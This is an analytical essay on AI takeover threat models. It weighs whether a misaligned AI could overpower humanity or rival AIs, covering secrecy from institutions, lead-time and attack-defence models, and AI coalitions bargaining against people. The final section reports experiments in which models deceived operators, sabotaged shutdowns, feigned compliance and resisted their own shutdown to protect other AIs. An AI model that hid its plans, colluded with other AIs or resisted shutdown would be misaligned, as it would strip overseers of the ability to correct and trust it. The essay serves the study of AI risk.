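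An AI also does not have to be self-sufficient to rule. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly control the world securely while still depending on people for important physical work. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the major decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hopes people would refuse. If they complied, they would be disempowered even though the AI could not survive without them.

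People have some leverage over an AI that depends on their labour. An AI that can't replace the staff of its power stations can't kill them all, and it is vulnerable to a strike. But a strike works only if enough people join, and an AI that could watch everyone and punish organisers might prevent that. The AI's need for human labour therefore protects people more against extinction than against losing power to it.

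### Staying hidden from institutions that use AI

Most of these plans rely on secrecy at least part of the time. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which a state can use as a threat, from covert ones, which lose their value once opponents know about them. An AI company's secret drone swarm, for example, is useful only while it stays secret, because the government would neutralise it if it knew. A misaligned AI would usually be in the company's position, at least until it had an ally or a territory that others hesitated to attack.

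Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as scattered incidents in which AIs steal or lie, but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most rebels avoid hopeless early attacks and act when they see a chance to win together, so a country can move quickly from peace to fighting. People may also get used to minor incidents and keep using the AIs because they are profitable.

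Institutions would also have AI, which they could use to find software flaws before an attacker did, watch for unusual purchases of computing power, or check what other AIs were doing. These tools would strengthen people's position only to the extent that people could rely on them. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to help both the defence of computer networks and attacks on them, and Karnofsky considers the case in which the AIs that people turn to for help are secretly working with the attacker. A simple program that monitors electricity use cannot collude with an attacker, but it may fail to detect a clever plot.

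### How much work already runs through AIs

People are quickly delegating skilled work to AIs. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work.

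Other evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025), which measures how well AI agents complete real, economically valuable projects from start to finish. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

These results make Karnofsky's starting point, an AI that can do the work of a remote employee, look much closer than it did in 2022, but they do not show that AI has reached it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that the projects in such tests are well-defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high score would therefore not mean that AI could do a whole digital job without people. The index also covers only digital work, so it gives little indication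 of whether AIs could run a power station or repair a robot.

Doing a share of the work is also different from holding a share of the power. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported large gaps in Claude's judgement when it had to choose goals. The 26% estimate is more recent and suggests that Claude's role has grown since. But an AI that leads a project may still have no money, servers or legal authority of its own, and the organization using it can give the project to somebody else. None of these figures measure whether an AI would want to seize power or could hide an attempt.

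They are most relevant to a takeover in which people hand power to the AI. An AI that leads research on its successors may influence them, and people may come to rely on it for the tests that would reveal a problem. Human supervision limits this risk only if the supervisors understand the work well enough to notice when something is wrong.

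## How hard it would be for one AI to overpower every other

The higher bar requires an AI to defeat all the other AIs as well as human institutions. Other AIs may be much harder to beat than people, because they may think as fast as the attacker and find the same software flaws. In the worked example, none of the five equal AIs could beat the rest. The case for a single winner therefore depends on one AI getting ahead, and it usually starts from lead time, which is how long the front-runner has before the next competitor matches its capability.

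### Bostrom's argument from lead time

Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the length of the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects could go through it at the same time without any of them getting far ahead. Between these extremes, either could happen. In his example, the takeoff lasts a year, with most of the progress in the last three months. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival entered the rapid phase.

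The rapid phase comes from a feedback loop. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

Rate of improvement = effort put into improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

At first, people do most of the work of improving an AI. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI does most of it, so each gain in ability speeds up the next. In one of his illustrations, an AI's capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, and improvement keeps getting easier as the AI becomes more capable. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months. Within 18 months of the crossover, the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was at the start.

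If a rival followed the same path six months behind and both AIs doubled in capability every 18 months, the leader would always be about 1.26 times as capable as the rival. On Bostrom's accelerating path, when the leader has improved a thousandfold since its crossover, the rival has improved only about fourfold, so the leader is about 260 times as capable. Even a one-month lead would make it about 40 times as capable at that point.

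These ratios depend on improvement getting steadily easier, which Bostrom assumes only for illustration. He says it is unclear how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level AI, and he expects any such pattern to stop holding near physical limits. Grace added in the reading group's discussion that most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project.

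Rivals can also copy the leader, and governments can tax it, break it up or take it over. Bostrom compares these pressures to a headwind, but doubts that they always grow with the lead. A project that is too far behind may be unable to use the leader's ideas, just as a cyclist who falls too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* replies that rivals need not depend on copying. Some may work in secret, so the leader does not know whom to attack. Rivals also need only enough power to block the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate.

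### Could slower progress still produce a winner?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slow takeoff would not rule out a decisive lead. He assumed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo believes that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated the world of 1910. No country was ever 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

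Kokotajlo argued that one project could get ahead of every rival without innovating faster than all of them combined. It would only have to keep its discoveries secret while using everybody else's published ones. It would then have more ideas to work with than any rival, even if it made only a small share of the discoveries. The project might keep its lead even if some of its secrets leaked. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but still took four more years to build its own.

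The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had borrowed, replied that a secretive project would fall behind if it didn't trade. It would need equipment and other companies' private technology, and projects that sold their products could grow much faster. A reader suggested that such a project could still sell the use of its AI without revealing how the AI worked, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could instead tax the booming economy to pay for a secret project.

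In 2014, in the discussion below Grace's summary, Christiano questioned how large the advantage would be. He argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

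Kokotajlo later found a different mistake and withdrew the original argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 50 ideas a year, so it is two years ahead. If research becomes ten times faster, the rivals discover 500 a year, and the same 100 ideas put the project about ten weeks ahead. A three-year lead at the new pace would require 1,500 secret ideas, as many as a 30-year lead at the old pace. The project would have to increase its stock of secrets fifteenfold, while much of its progress comes from public research that helps its rivals just as much.

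Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of that length would probably be decisive if a project could keep it. He also thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company. Such a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AIs, would not have to fight the US government, because it might capture the government through lobbying and activism. This route is a better argument that an AI could overpower humanity than that it could overpower every other AI. An AI that captured a government would have taken power from people in that country, but it might still face equally capable AIs elsewhere.

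### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the argument about leads into a race between an attack and a defence. In their simplest model there are two AIs, and four lengths of time matter:

- Takeoff time is how long an AI takes, once it exists, to be acting freely on its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is how long after the leader's takeoff begins the rival's takeoff begins.
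- Attack time is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the rival needs, after its own takeoff, to plan and complete a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers any opponent that has not finished its defence, and fails against one that has. The leader therefore wins if its attack comes first:

Takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

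Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

Attack time < lag time + defence time

Because the rival starts late, it has to defend itself faster than the leader attacks, by enough to make up for the lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the rival loses before it can begin to defend itself. If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins even when the two AIs start together.

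Bostrom thought that a takeoff that sped up towards the end would help the leader. In this model the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because the model assumes that both AIs' takeoffs last equally long and that the result depends only on which one finishes first. If an AI that is 260 times as capable as its rival is also more likely to break through a completed defence, the shape does matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this, and leave open whether a model based on relative capability would be better.

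#### From 0.003 to nearly 1

To show how the model produces probabilities, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine somebody who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the six possible orders:

| Order, from longest to shortest | Assumed probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
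| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on the probability of a single winner, because the leader might also win in some of the remaining cases.

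A more precise method gives each length of time an average and a spread. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use normal distributions (bell curves) and calculate how often the attack time is shorter than the other two combined. The numbers below are averages, with standard deviations in brackets, and the unit could be days.

| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
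| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | About 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

In the top row, the rival needs 63 days on average and the attacker needs 6. In the bottom row, the rival needs 18 and the attacker needs 30. The attacker's chance of success falls from near certainty to about 1 in 300, although the defence is equally fast in both rows.

All these inputs are assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that nobody can yet assign precise values to them, though they provisionally argue that the leader would have the advantage. Their evidence comes from computer security. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender repairs a different flaw from the one the attacker found. Defence becomes easier only when the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws, so large investments may favour defenders even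 if small ones favour attackers.

Small changes can also reverse the result. In another example, attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one unit. If a shortage of resources makes both attack and defence take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attacker needs 150 units and the defender needs 126, so the attack fails. Developers could also shorten a defending AI's defence time by repairing flaws before its takeoff ends.

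#### The assumptions that matter most

The simple model has eight explicit assumptions, and several of them make a single winner look more likely than it may be:

- *There is only one rival.* With more rivals, the leader has to win the race against each of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it needed 6 days to defeat one rival but 24 to defeat four at once, it would lose to any rival that could be ready in 18.
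- *The leader always attacks as soon as it can.* A real AI might hold back if it thought failure likely, or if failure would cost it valuable trade or bring retaliation.
- *Each AI knows whether it is ahead.* An AI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself, because the true leader could strike before its own attack was ready.
- *The AIs cannot bargain.* Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this on the grounds that the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway. They concede that large gains from trade might persuade it to keep an agreement.
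- *There is one round, with a certain result.* The rival gets no second chance, and a completed defence never fails. Real defences can fail, which would help the attacker, but a damaged rival might also recover and strike back.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first three of these in more complex versions of the model and leave the other two for later work. Having many rivals and not knowing who is ahead both make a single winner less likely. The general inequality holds up better under these changes than any of the probabilities do.

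### The same attacker against humans

The model also helps to compare the difficulty of overpowering every rival AI with that of overpowering only humanity, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise against using it for conflicts between AIs and people and recommend economists' models of conflict instead. Humans have no takeoff, so takeoff time and lag time have no obvious meaning for them. Disempowering humanity would also probably resemble a conventional war more than a cyberattack, which might destroy an AI in one blow.

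A rough adaptation replaces lag time with the time people take to notice the danger and start responding. The top row below uses the averages from the second set of distributions above, and the numbers for humans are invented. All figures are in days.

| Defender | Attack time | Delay before defence begins | Defence time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI | 30 | 15 | 3 | Attack fails, 30 to 18 |
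| Unprepared human institutions | 60 | 40 | 90 | Attack succeeds, 60 to 130 |
| Prepared human institutions | 60 | 10 | 5 | Attack fails, 60 to 15 |

The attacker needs twice as long to overpower humans as to overpower its rival, perhaps because it has to build physical weapons. It still beats the unprepared human institutions, because they take 40 days to notice the threat and 90 more to organise. So it can overpower humanity but not its rival, provided that the rival does not protect people. If the rival extended its defence to human institutions within 60 days, the attack on humanity would also fail.

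The bottom row shows how much preparation might matter. People who monitored their data centres closely and had already agreed on how to shut them down could stop the attack even if they thought much more slowly than the AI.

An AI might also defeat every other AI and still lose to humans. With a 60-day lead and a cyberattack that took 6 days, it could disable its rival long before the rival was ready, but prepared institutions might then shut it down. The world would have been unipolar in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense, even though the AI never overpowered humanity.

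### How fast a lead would have to grow

In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote that Bostrom's feedback loop produces a single winner only if the self-improving AI doubles its capability in much less time than its nearest competitor needs to catch up. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of three months, the leader doubles twice and becomes four times as capable. With a doubling time of one week, it doubles 26 times and becomes about 67 million times as capable.

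Millidge doubts that doublings will be nearly that fast. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader six months ahead could train only one or two successors before its rival caught up. Clever ideas would not remove the delay, because chip and electricity supplies take months or years to expand. Returns to research also seem to diminish. Each further improvement of the same size takes much more computing power, and steady progress in algorithms may have required a rapidly growing number of researchers.

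Millidge leans against very rapid self-improvement, but only weakly, because much of the reasoning assumes that an AI would improve itself the way companies now improve their models. It might instead learn new skills as it works, as people do, without a new training run. Software around the model, such as its tools and memory, can also change much faster than the model itself.

Even an AI with a large lead in capability would have to turn that lead into control before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way to do this. An AI with access to a rival developer's computers could delete the rival AI, or spoil its training with small errors that no one noticed. Political influence and wealth would probably take too long to build up if the lead lasted only months. Ordinary computer security at AI companies therefore affects whether one AI can defeat the others.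 Millidge points out that protections against a hostile AI would also make it harder for a well-meaning AI to remove hostile competitors.

Even without a quick victory, the leading AI might win by growing a little faster than everyone else for a long time. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a player with more territory gets more cities and science, which help take more territory. An early lead often decides the game against computer-controlled opponents, but human opponents notice the lead and ally against the player who has it. Millidge expects capable AIs to do the same, so an AI that could beat any one rival could not beat them all together.

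An alliance of this kind would make it harder for one AI to overpower every other, but it would make people safer only if its members also wanted to protect them.

### Why a gap in test scores is not a gap in power

Current leads in AI are short. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones, and several companies are competing closely at the front. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report on whether an AI lead can keep growing, notes that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls.

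A lead of a few months would be more than enough for the leader to win in the Lag-Attack-Defense model if an attack took days, but too short to satisfy Millidge's condition if each round of self-improvement took three to six months. Benchmarks don't measure how long an attack or a defence would take.

Scores can also hide large differences between models. When two models both get nearly everything right, the test cannot show which is better at harder tasks, and a company may have a stronger model that it has not released. In a conflict, a slightly worse model running on ten times as many computers might be more dangerous. Access to weapons, money or opponents' networks would also matter. For an open-weight model, much of this depends on whoever runs it, not on the company that trained it.

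*Decisive Economic Advantage* treats AI capability, how widely an economy uses AI, and how much computing hardware it has as separate factors. It simulates competition between a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40–60% of the simulations, the leader's income grew to 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. In nearly all of these cases, better AI sped up AI progress. But in 82 of the 4,000, the leader gained lasting economic dominance without that feedback, mostly by investing its profits in more hardware. The follower could have models about as good as the leader's and still fall further behind.

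The gap took a median of about 10 years to open when AI accelerated its own progress, although it took only three in some simulations. When the leader relied on accumulating wealth and hardware, the median was about 14.5 years. The percentages follow from the chosen assumptions and are not a forecast. The model also leaves out alliances and third parties, and tracks income instead of military power.

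A much poorer rival might still be impossible to conquer if it had nuclear weapons. Rodriguez, in a summary of a podcast episode on AI and nuclear deterrence, argues that even an AI-enabled first strike that was 95% effective would not reliably secure dominance. Such a strike against 400 warheads would leave 20. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep to hit even with AI-assisted targeting, but the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more exposed. A very fast takeoff could also leave the rival too little time to protect those networks.

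## Whether rival AIs would join forces against humans

An AI that can't beat its rivals might make a deal with them instead. In the first version of the worked example, two AIs together can overpower undefended humans, but neither can alone. If they can coordinate, they have what Carlsmith calls a coordination advantage. Whether they would use it depends on what each would gain and how far they could trust each other.

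### Why superintelligences might cooperate

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if twenty superintelligences with different goals lived alongside humanity, they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with people. He also thought people could not prevent this by setting the AIs against each other, because AIs that could reason about one another's code might behave almost like a single agent.

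The argument has five steps:

1. People can switch off, retrain or replace any of the AIs, so each misaligned AI would be safer if people lost that power.
2. The AIs are more likely to succeed together than separately, and cooperation spares them the cost of fighting each other.
3. They can make agreements that each expects the others to keep.
4. People cannot take part in such agreements.
5. Each AI therefore does better in a coalition that excludes people than in an alliance with them.

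AIs do not need similar goals to join forces against humans. Suppose two AIs each value controlling everything at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If people switch both off, each gets 0. If the AIs remove people together and then toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average, so both gain by cooperating even though only one can win. If their goals were exact opposites, so that each valued the other's victory at −1, the coin toss would be worth 0 on average, no better than being switched off. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could build such a pair with current methods.

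One critic of this reasoning objected that these payoffs don't single out people as the victims, since one AI could equally well ally with humans against the other AI. The objection is sound as long as people still have real power. The case for AIs joining forces against humans therefore depends on the claim that AIs can make reliable agreements with each other but not with people.

Yudkowsky believes this because a superintelligence might be able to check another's code and predict whether it would keep a promise, whereas people could not. A defender of his view imagined an AI that invents a weapon able to kill all humans and all other AIs. The AI has already bound itself not to use such weapons against any agent that can inspect its code and has verifiably made the same commitment. Other AIs can meet both conditions but humans can meet neither, so only the AIs would be safe, even if they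 felt no loyalty to each other and no hatred of people.

It is unclear when AIs will be able to read each other in this way. Developers cannot yet reliably work out a model's goals from its internal workings, and a rival AI would face the same problem, usually without access to the other model's files. This version of the argument applies to AIs that have solved this problem, and those AIs may be much more advanced than the first ones able to threaten people.

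#### Merging and binding agreements

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2019 that AIs will probably be able to cooperate more easily and reliably than people. They could, for example, merge into a single agent whose goals combined theirs, weighted by their strength. If a stronger AI wanted red paperclips and a weaker one wanted blue, the merged agent might make 70% red and 30% blue. The original AIs would not have to trust each other afterwards, because they would no longer exist as separate agents.

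The economist Robin Hanson suggested that powerful AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that people might be safe under the same laws, because robbing humans would weaken a system that protected the AIs' own property. Wei Dai questioned this, arguing that AIs that could merge would have much less need of such laws.

#### An argument from faster negotiation

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, finds the arguments about code and merging plausible but unnecessary. He thinks it is enough that AIs can negotiate with each other much faster and more precisely than with people. Suppose people offer an AI a reward for exposing its rivals. Before it next meets with people, the AI may have negotiated with those rivals thousands of times. It can use the offer to get better terms from them, or they can find out about the offer and outbid it, without people there to respond.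 The rivals can also offer more because they are dividing up a far larger prize.

Ruthenis compares an alliance of rival AIs to oligarchs who fear and hate each other but jointly exploit a country. The partition of Africa by rival European powers is similar. In both cases, the strong parties exclude the weak one without liking each other.

Fast negotiation can help AIs reach an agreement, but it doesn't make them keep it. Trading programs, for example, exchange offers in milliseconds and remain competitors. One of Ruthenis's readers pointed out that much software handles a request and keeps no memory of it. An AI that checks a patient's treatment plan and then assesses a building's safety in this way has little opportunity to form an alliance. The argument that AIs would join forces is stronger for those that work for long periods, remember what they have done and deal repeatedly with the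 same rivals.

### The bargain in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes in detail how such a deal might work. Two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, race to build superintelligence. The companies' AIs strike a deal in both of the story's two endings.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| American AI | Agent-5, misaligned | Safer-4, loyal to its American operators |
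| Chinese AI | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| Real terms | The AIs support each other against humans, and a joint successor serves both | Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest |
| What governments hear | The successor will want both countries to flourish | The White House gets an accurate report and China a false one |
| Result for people | The successor kills almost everyone in 2030 | DeepCent-2 betrays China's government, and people live under a US-led world government |

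In the race ending, each AI persuades its own country's armed forces that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both governments give their AIs more control over weapons and factories. In 2029 the AIs propose peace. Both countries agree to replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a new system the two AIs designed together. Consensus-1 has no rival, so the coalition ends as a singleton although neither founder has defeated the other.

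In 2028, Agent-5 is far beyond the best human experts in every field, while DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman. They still make a deal to avoid fighting each other.

In the slowdown ending, almost the same method leads to a different result because one of the negotiators represents people, or at least Americans. AIs' ability to make binding agreements is therefore dangerous when every party to the agreement wants people out of the way, but it is not bad for people in itself.

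#### How the AIs enforce the deal

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs do not trust each other at all. They design a new AI whose overriding aim is to enforce their treaty, along with chips that can run only that AI. Both countries then replace their old chips in stages and inspect each other's progress. They don't have to find every hidden chip, because once most chips run the new AI, a country that breaks the treaty has to fight its own computers as well as its opponent's.

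*AI 2027* gives an example in which one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete. If each side's infrastructure has a strength of 100, the defector has 70 left. It faces the 30 it has already converted and all 100 of its opponent's, so it is outmatched 130 to 70.

The method works less well when one side is much stronger. Suppose the defector starts with 200 chips and its opponent with 100. When the replacement is 10% complete, the defector still has 180 against 120. It loses its advantage only once it has converted a quarter of its chips. A weaker AI would therefore want the stronger one to start first, or to begin with its most important chips. *AI 2027* suggests in a note that those chips be replaced first, so that a side breaking the treaty would lose a lot fairly early in the process.

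#### Objections to the bargain

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that rival AIs could carry out a deal to build a shared successor. A weaker AI may be unable to tell whether a stronger one is cheating in the successor's design. Combining their values may also be extremely hard if each AI's values are tangled up with the rest of its workings. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need over a year to extract its own values and transfer them with more than 99% accuracy. During that time, people might become suspicious or somebody might build a better AI.

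Gatlen suggests a lottery as a simpler deal. Suppose that in a war Agent-5 would have a 40% chance of winning and DeepCent's AI a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that both would be destroyed. They could instead agree to delete one of themselves at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that its rival does. Each would double its chance of survival. But the loser would have every reason to resist deletion, and no stronger third party could force it to comply.

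These objections are strongest against a merger. To take power from people, AIs may only need to divide territory or promise not to defend humans, and neither requires them to combine their values. For example, the treaty in the slowdown ending divides up resources in space. But the weaker AI would still need some assurance that the stronger one would respect the division later.

A deal between AIs might also leave something for people. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later scenario in which two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, its treaty allows one AI at most 25% of the resources in space and another at most 50%. People can get some of the rest through companies and markets, but they would still depend on the superintelligence that enforced the treaty.

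### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the idea that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The others can carry on | The plan fails |
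| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visibility |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Drexler thinks developers can often choose the conditions in the right-hand column, and have practical reasons to. For example, a company might ask several different AIs to propose a plan and others to look for faults in it. This would improve the plan, and any of the critics could expose a deception. Drexler is mainly concerned with systems that answer questions, and he does not think useful intelligence requires agents with long-term aims.

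In a 2022 exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that it would be hubris to expect to outwit twenty entities much smarter than oneself. He said they would notice if they could all do better by cooperating, whatever incentives people had arranged. Drexler answered that he only had to show that some arrangements of AIs would not collude, whereas his opponents were claiming that all would. Yudkowsky conceded that there must be some set of twenty superintelligences in which one would betray the rest, but doubted that people could find such a set with current training methods.

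Yudkowsky also accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate. He asked what people could do with them to prevent stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could help design and build defences in advance. Defenders would move first and could have far more resources than an attacker that appeared later.

Adding more AIs may not always make collusion harder. One reader noted that dictators keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier to gather enough people for a coup. Whether more AIs make collusion harder or easier depends on how many a plot needs. If two are enough, as in the first version of the worked example, each additional AI could join a plot or defend people against it.

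Drexler makes a good case that one organisation could arrange its own AIs so that they did not collude. It is less clear that anyone could do this for AIs belonging to competing companies and states. The leading AIs may be few in number, have similar training and deal with each other repeatedly over the internet, and no single developer controls those conditions.

### Can AIs that plan to fight later cooperate now?

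The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives a different reason for doubting that a coalition would last. If every AI wants the whole universe for its own purposes, each is a mortal threat to the others as well as to humans. They might agree to build up their strength, defeat humanity together and then fight each other for the universe, but each would be tempted to attack its partner first.

titotal illustrates this with two AIs, A and B. The numbers are invented percentage chances of final victory, with A's first.

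| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50 : 50 | 10 : 51 |
| A strikes | 51 : 10 | 20 : 20 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by striking and 50 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 20 by striking and 10 by waiting. Striking is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore strike and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

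In titotal's example, the two AIs' chances of winning add up to 100% if both wait, 61% if one strikes and 40% if both strike. If people keep power whenever neither AI wins, their chances of doing so are 0%, 39% and 60% respectively, so they are safest when the AIs trust each other least.

#### What a one-point temptation shows

The dilemma depends on the single percentage point an AI gains by attacking a partner that waits. If a successful first strike gave it 49 percent instead of 51, it would do better to wait as long as its partner did too. Both waiting would then be stable, because neither AI could gain by striking alone. Both striking would also be stable, so each AI would still need confidence that the other would wait.

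If *p* is the probability that the partner waits, the two choices are worth:

Waiting: 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 40*p*

Striking: 49*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 29*p*

Waiting is better only if *p* is more than 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold falls quickly as a first strike becomes less rewarding.

| Striker's chance of victory if its partner waits | Confidence the striker needs in its partner before waiting is better |
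|---|---|
| 51% | No amount is enough |
| 49% | 91% |
| 45% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% |

A slightly different payoff therefore makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily likely. The table also suggests that good computer security might make a coalition against people more stable. If every AI's data centres are hard to attack, no AI can easily conquer the others, so each has less to fear from its partners.

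#### Reasons to betray a partner and reasons not to

titotal has other reasons to expect betrayal. An AI that is growing slowly has an incentive to attack a faster one before it falls too far behind. Some AIs may want people alive, even for unpleasant purposes, and would have to sabotage any plan to kill them. An AI that wants people's trust could also report its rivals, which would make it look friendly and weaken a competitor at the same time.

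Some of titotal's readers answered that the AIs could each agree to take a share instead of fighting for everything. They cited a 1995 article by the political scientist Fearon. War is costly, so both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Rational opponents may still fight if each hides its true strength or cannot credibly promise to keep the settlement. One reader remarked that these problems are very common among states. AIs may be better at solving them, but that is the point in dispute.

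The result also depends on how much an AI values a partial victory. titotal assumes that an AI wants as many resources as possible. Suppose the value of resources to the AI rises with their square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A guaranteed half is then worth about 71% as much as everything, while a 51% chance of everything is worth 51% as much, so the AI would much prefer to share.

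### What a coalition needs

To attack together, AIs have to communicate, or at least predict each other well enough to choose the same plan. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers cut off communication between copies of a misaligned AI and question them separately. The copies all give the same simple excuse but contradict each other when the researchers ask for details. An attack on the world's governments would require AIs to agree on far more details, and AIs from different companies would know less about each other than those copies do.

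Rival AIs would also need to verify each other's promises. An AI that receives an offer of alliance might suspect that humans sent the offer as a test, or that the sender plans to betray it. Evidence that the sender is capable would not be enough, because a more capable partner could also do more harm if it broke the alliance.

Rival AIs that joined forces would have to divide the gains. In *AI 2027*, the stronger AI gets the larger share, but real AIs might disagree about which is stronger, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength. New AIs would also keep appearing, and any of them might demand a share or offer to help people in exchange for a better deal.

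The hardest condition to meet may be that the AIs can commit not to turn on each other after victory. Suppose three AIs, each with a strength of 60, overpower humanity together. Any two of them could then use their combined strength of 120 to eliminate the third, and all three know this before they begin. An AI that expected to be the victim would refuse to join unless something prevented the betrayal, such as a joint successor or chips that enforced the agreement.

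An AI might join a coalition against humans even if it would probably not be the final winner, as long as the alternative was worse. Suppose it expects the attack to have a 60% chance of success, and expects a one-in-three chance of being the final winner if the attack succeeds. Its overall chance of winning is then 20%. If it thinks it has only a 10% chance of achieving its goals under human control, it would do better to join. If people could credibly offer it more than a 20% chance, it would do better to refuse.

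### Experiments on cooperation between models

No experiment has tested whether superintelligences would unite against people, but researchers have studied how current models treat one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, researchers gave eight models tasks that conflicted with another AI's survival. All eight sometimes protected the other AI, although nobody had asked them to. They included models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers.

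*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario, in which a fictional company instructs Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI. The researchers had told the models only about their past interactions with that AI. Some models introduced errors into their answers, interfered with the shutdown or pretended to comply.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that AI models disobeyed instructions to protect another AI at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. That is the highest rate, so it does not show how often a typical model would disobey. Models did this more often when the other AI had been cooperative, but they sometimes protected uncooperative ones too. They also resisted their own shutdown more when another AI was present. The fictional company in the test was called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, and a model that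 knew that scenario might have treated the test as a story.

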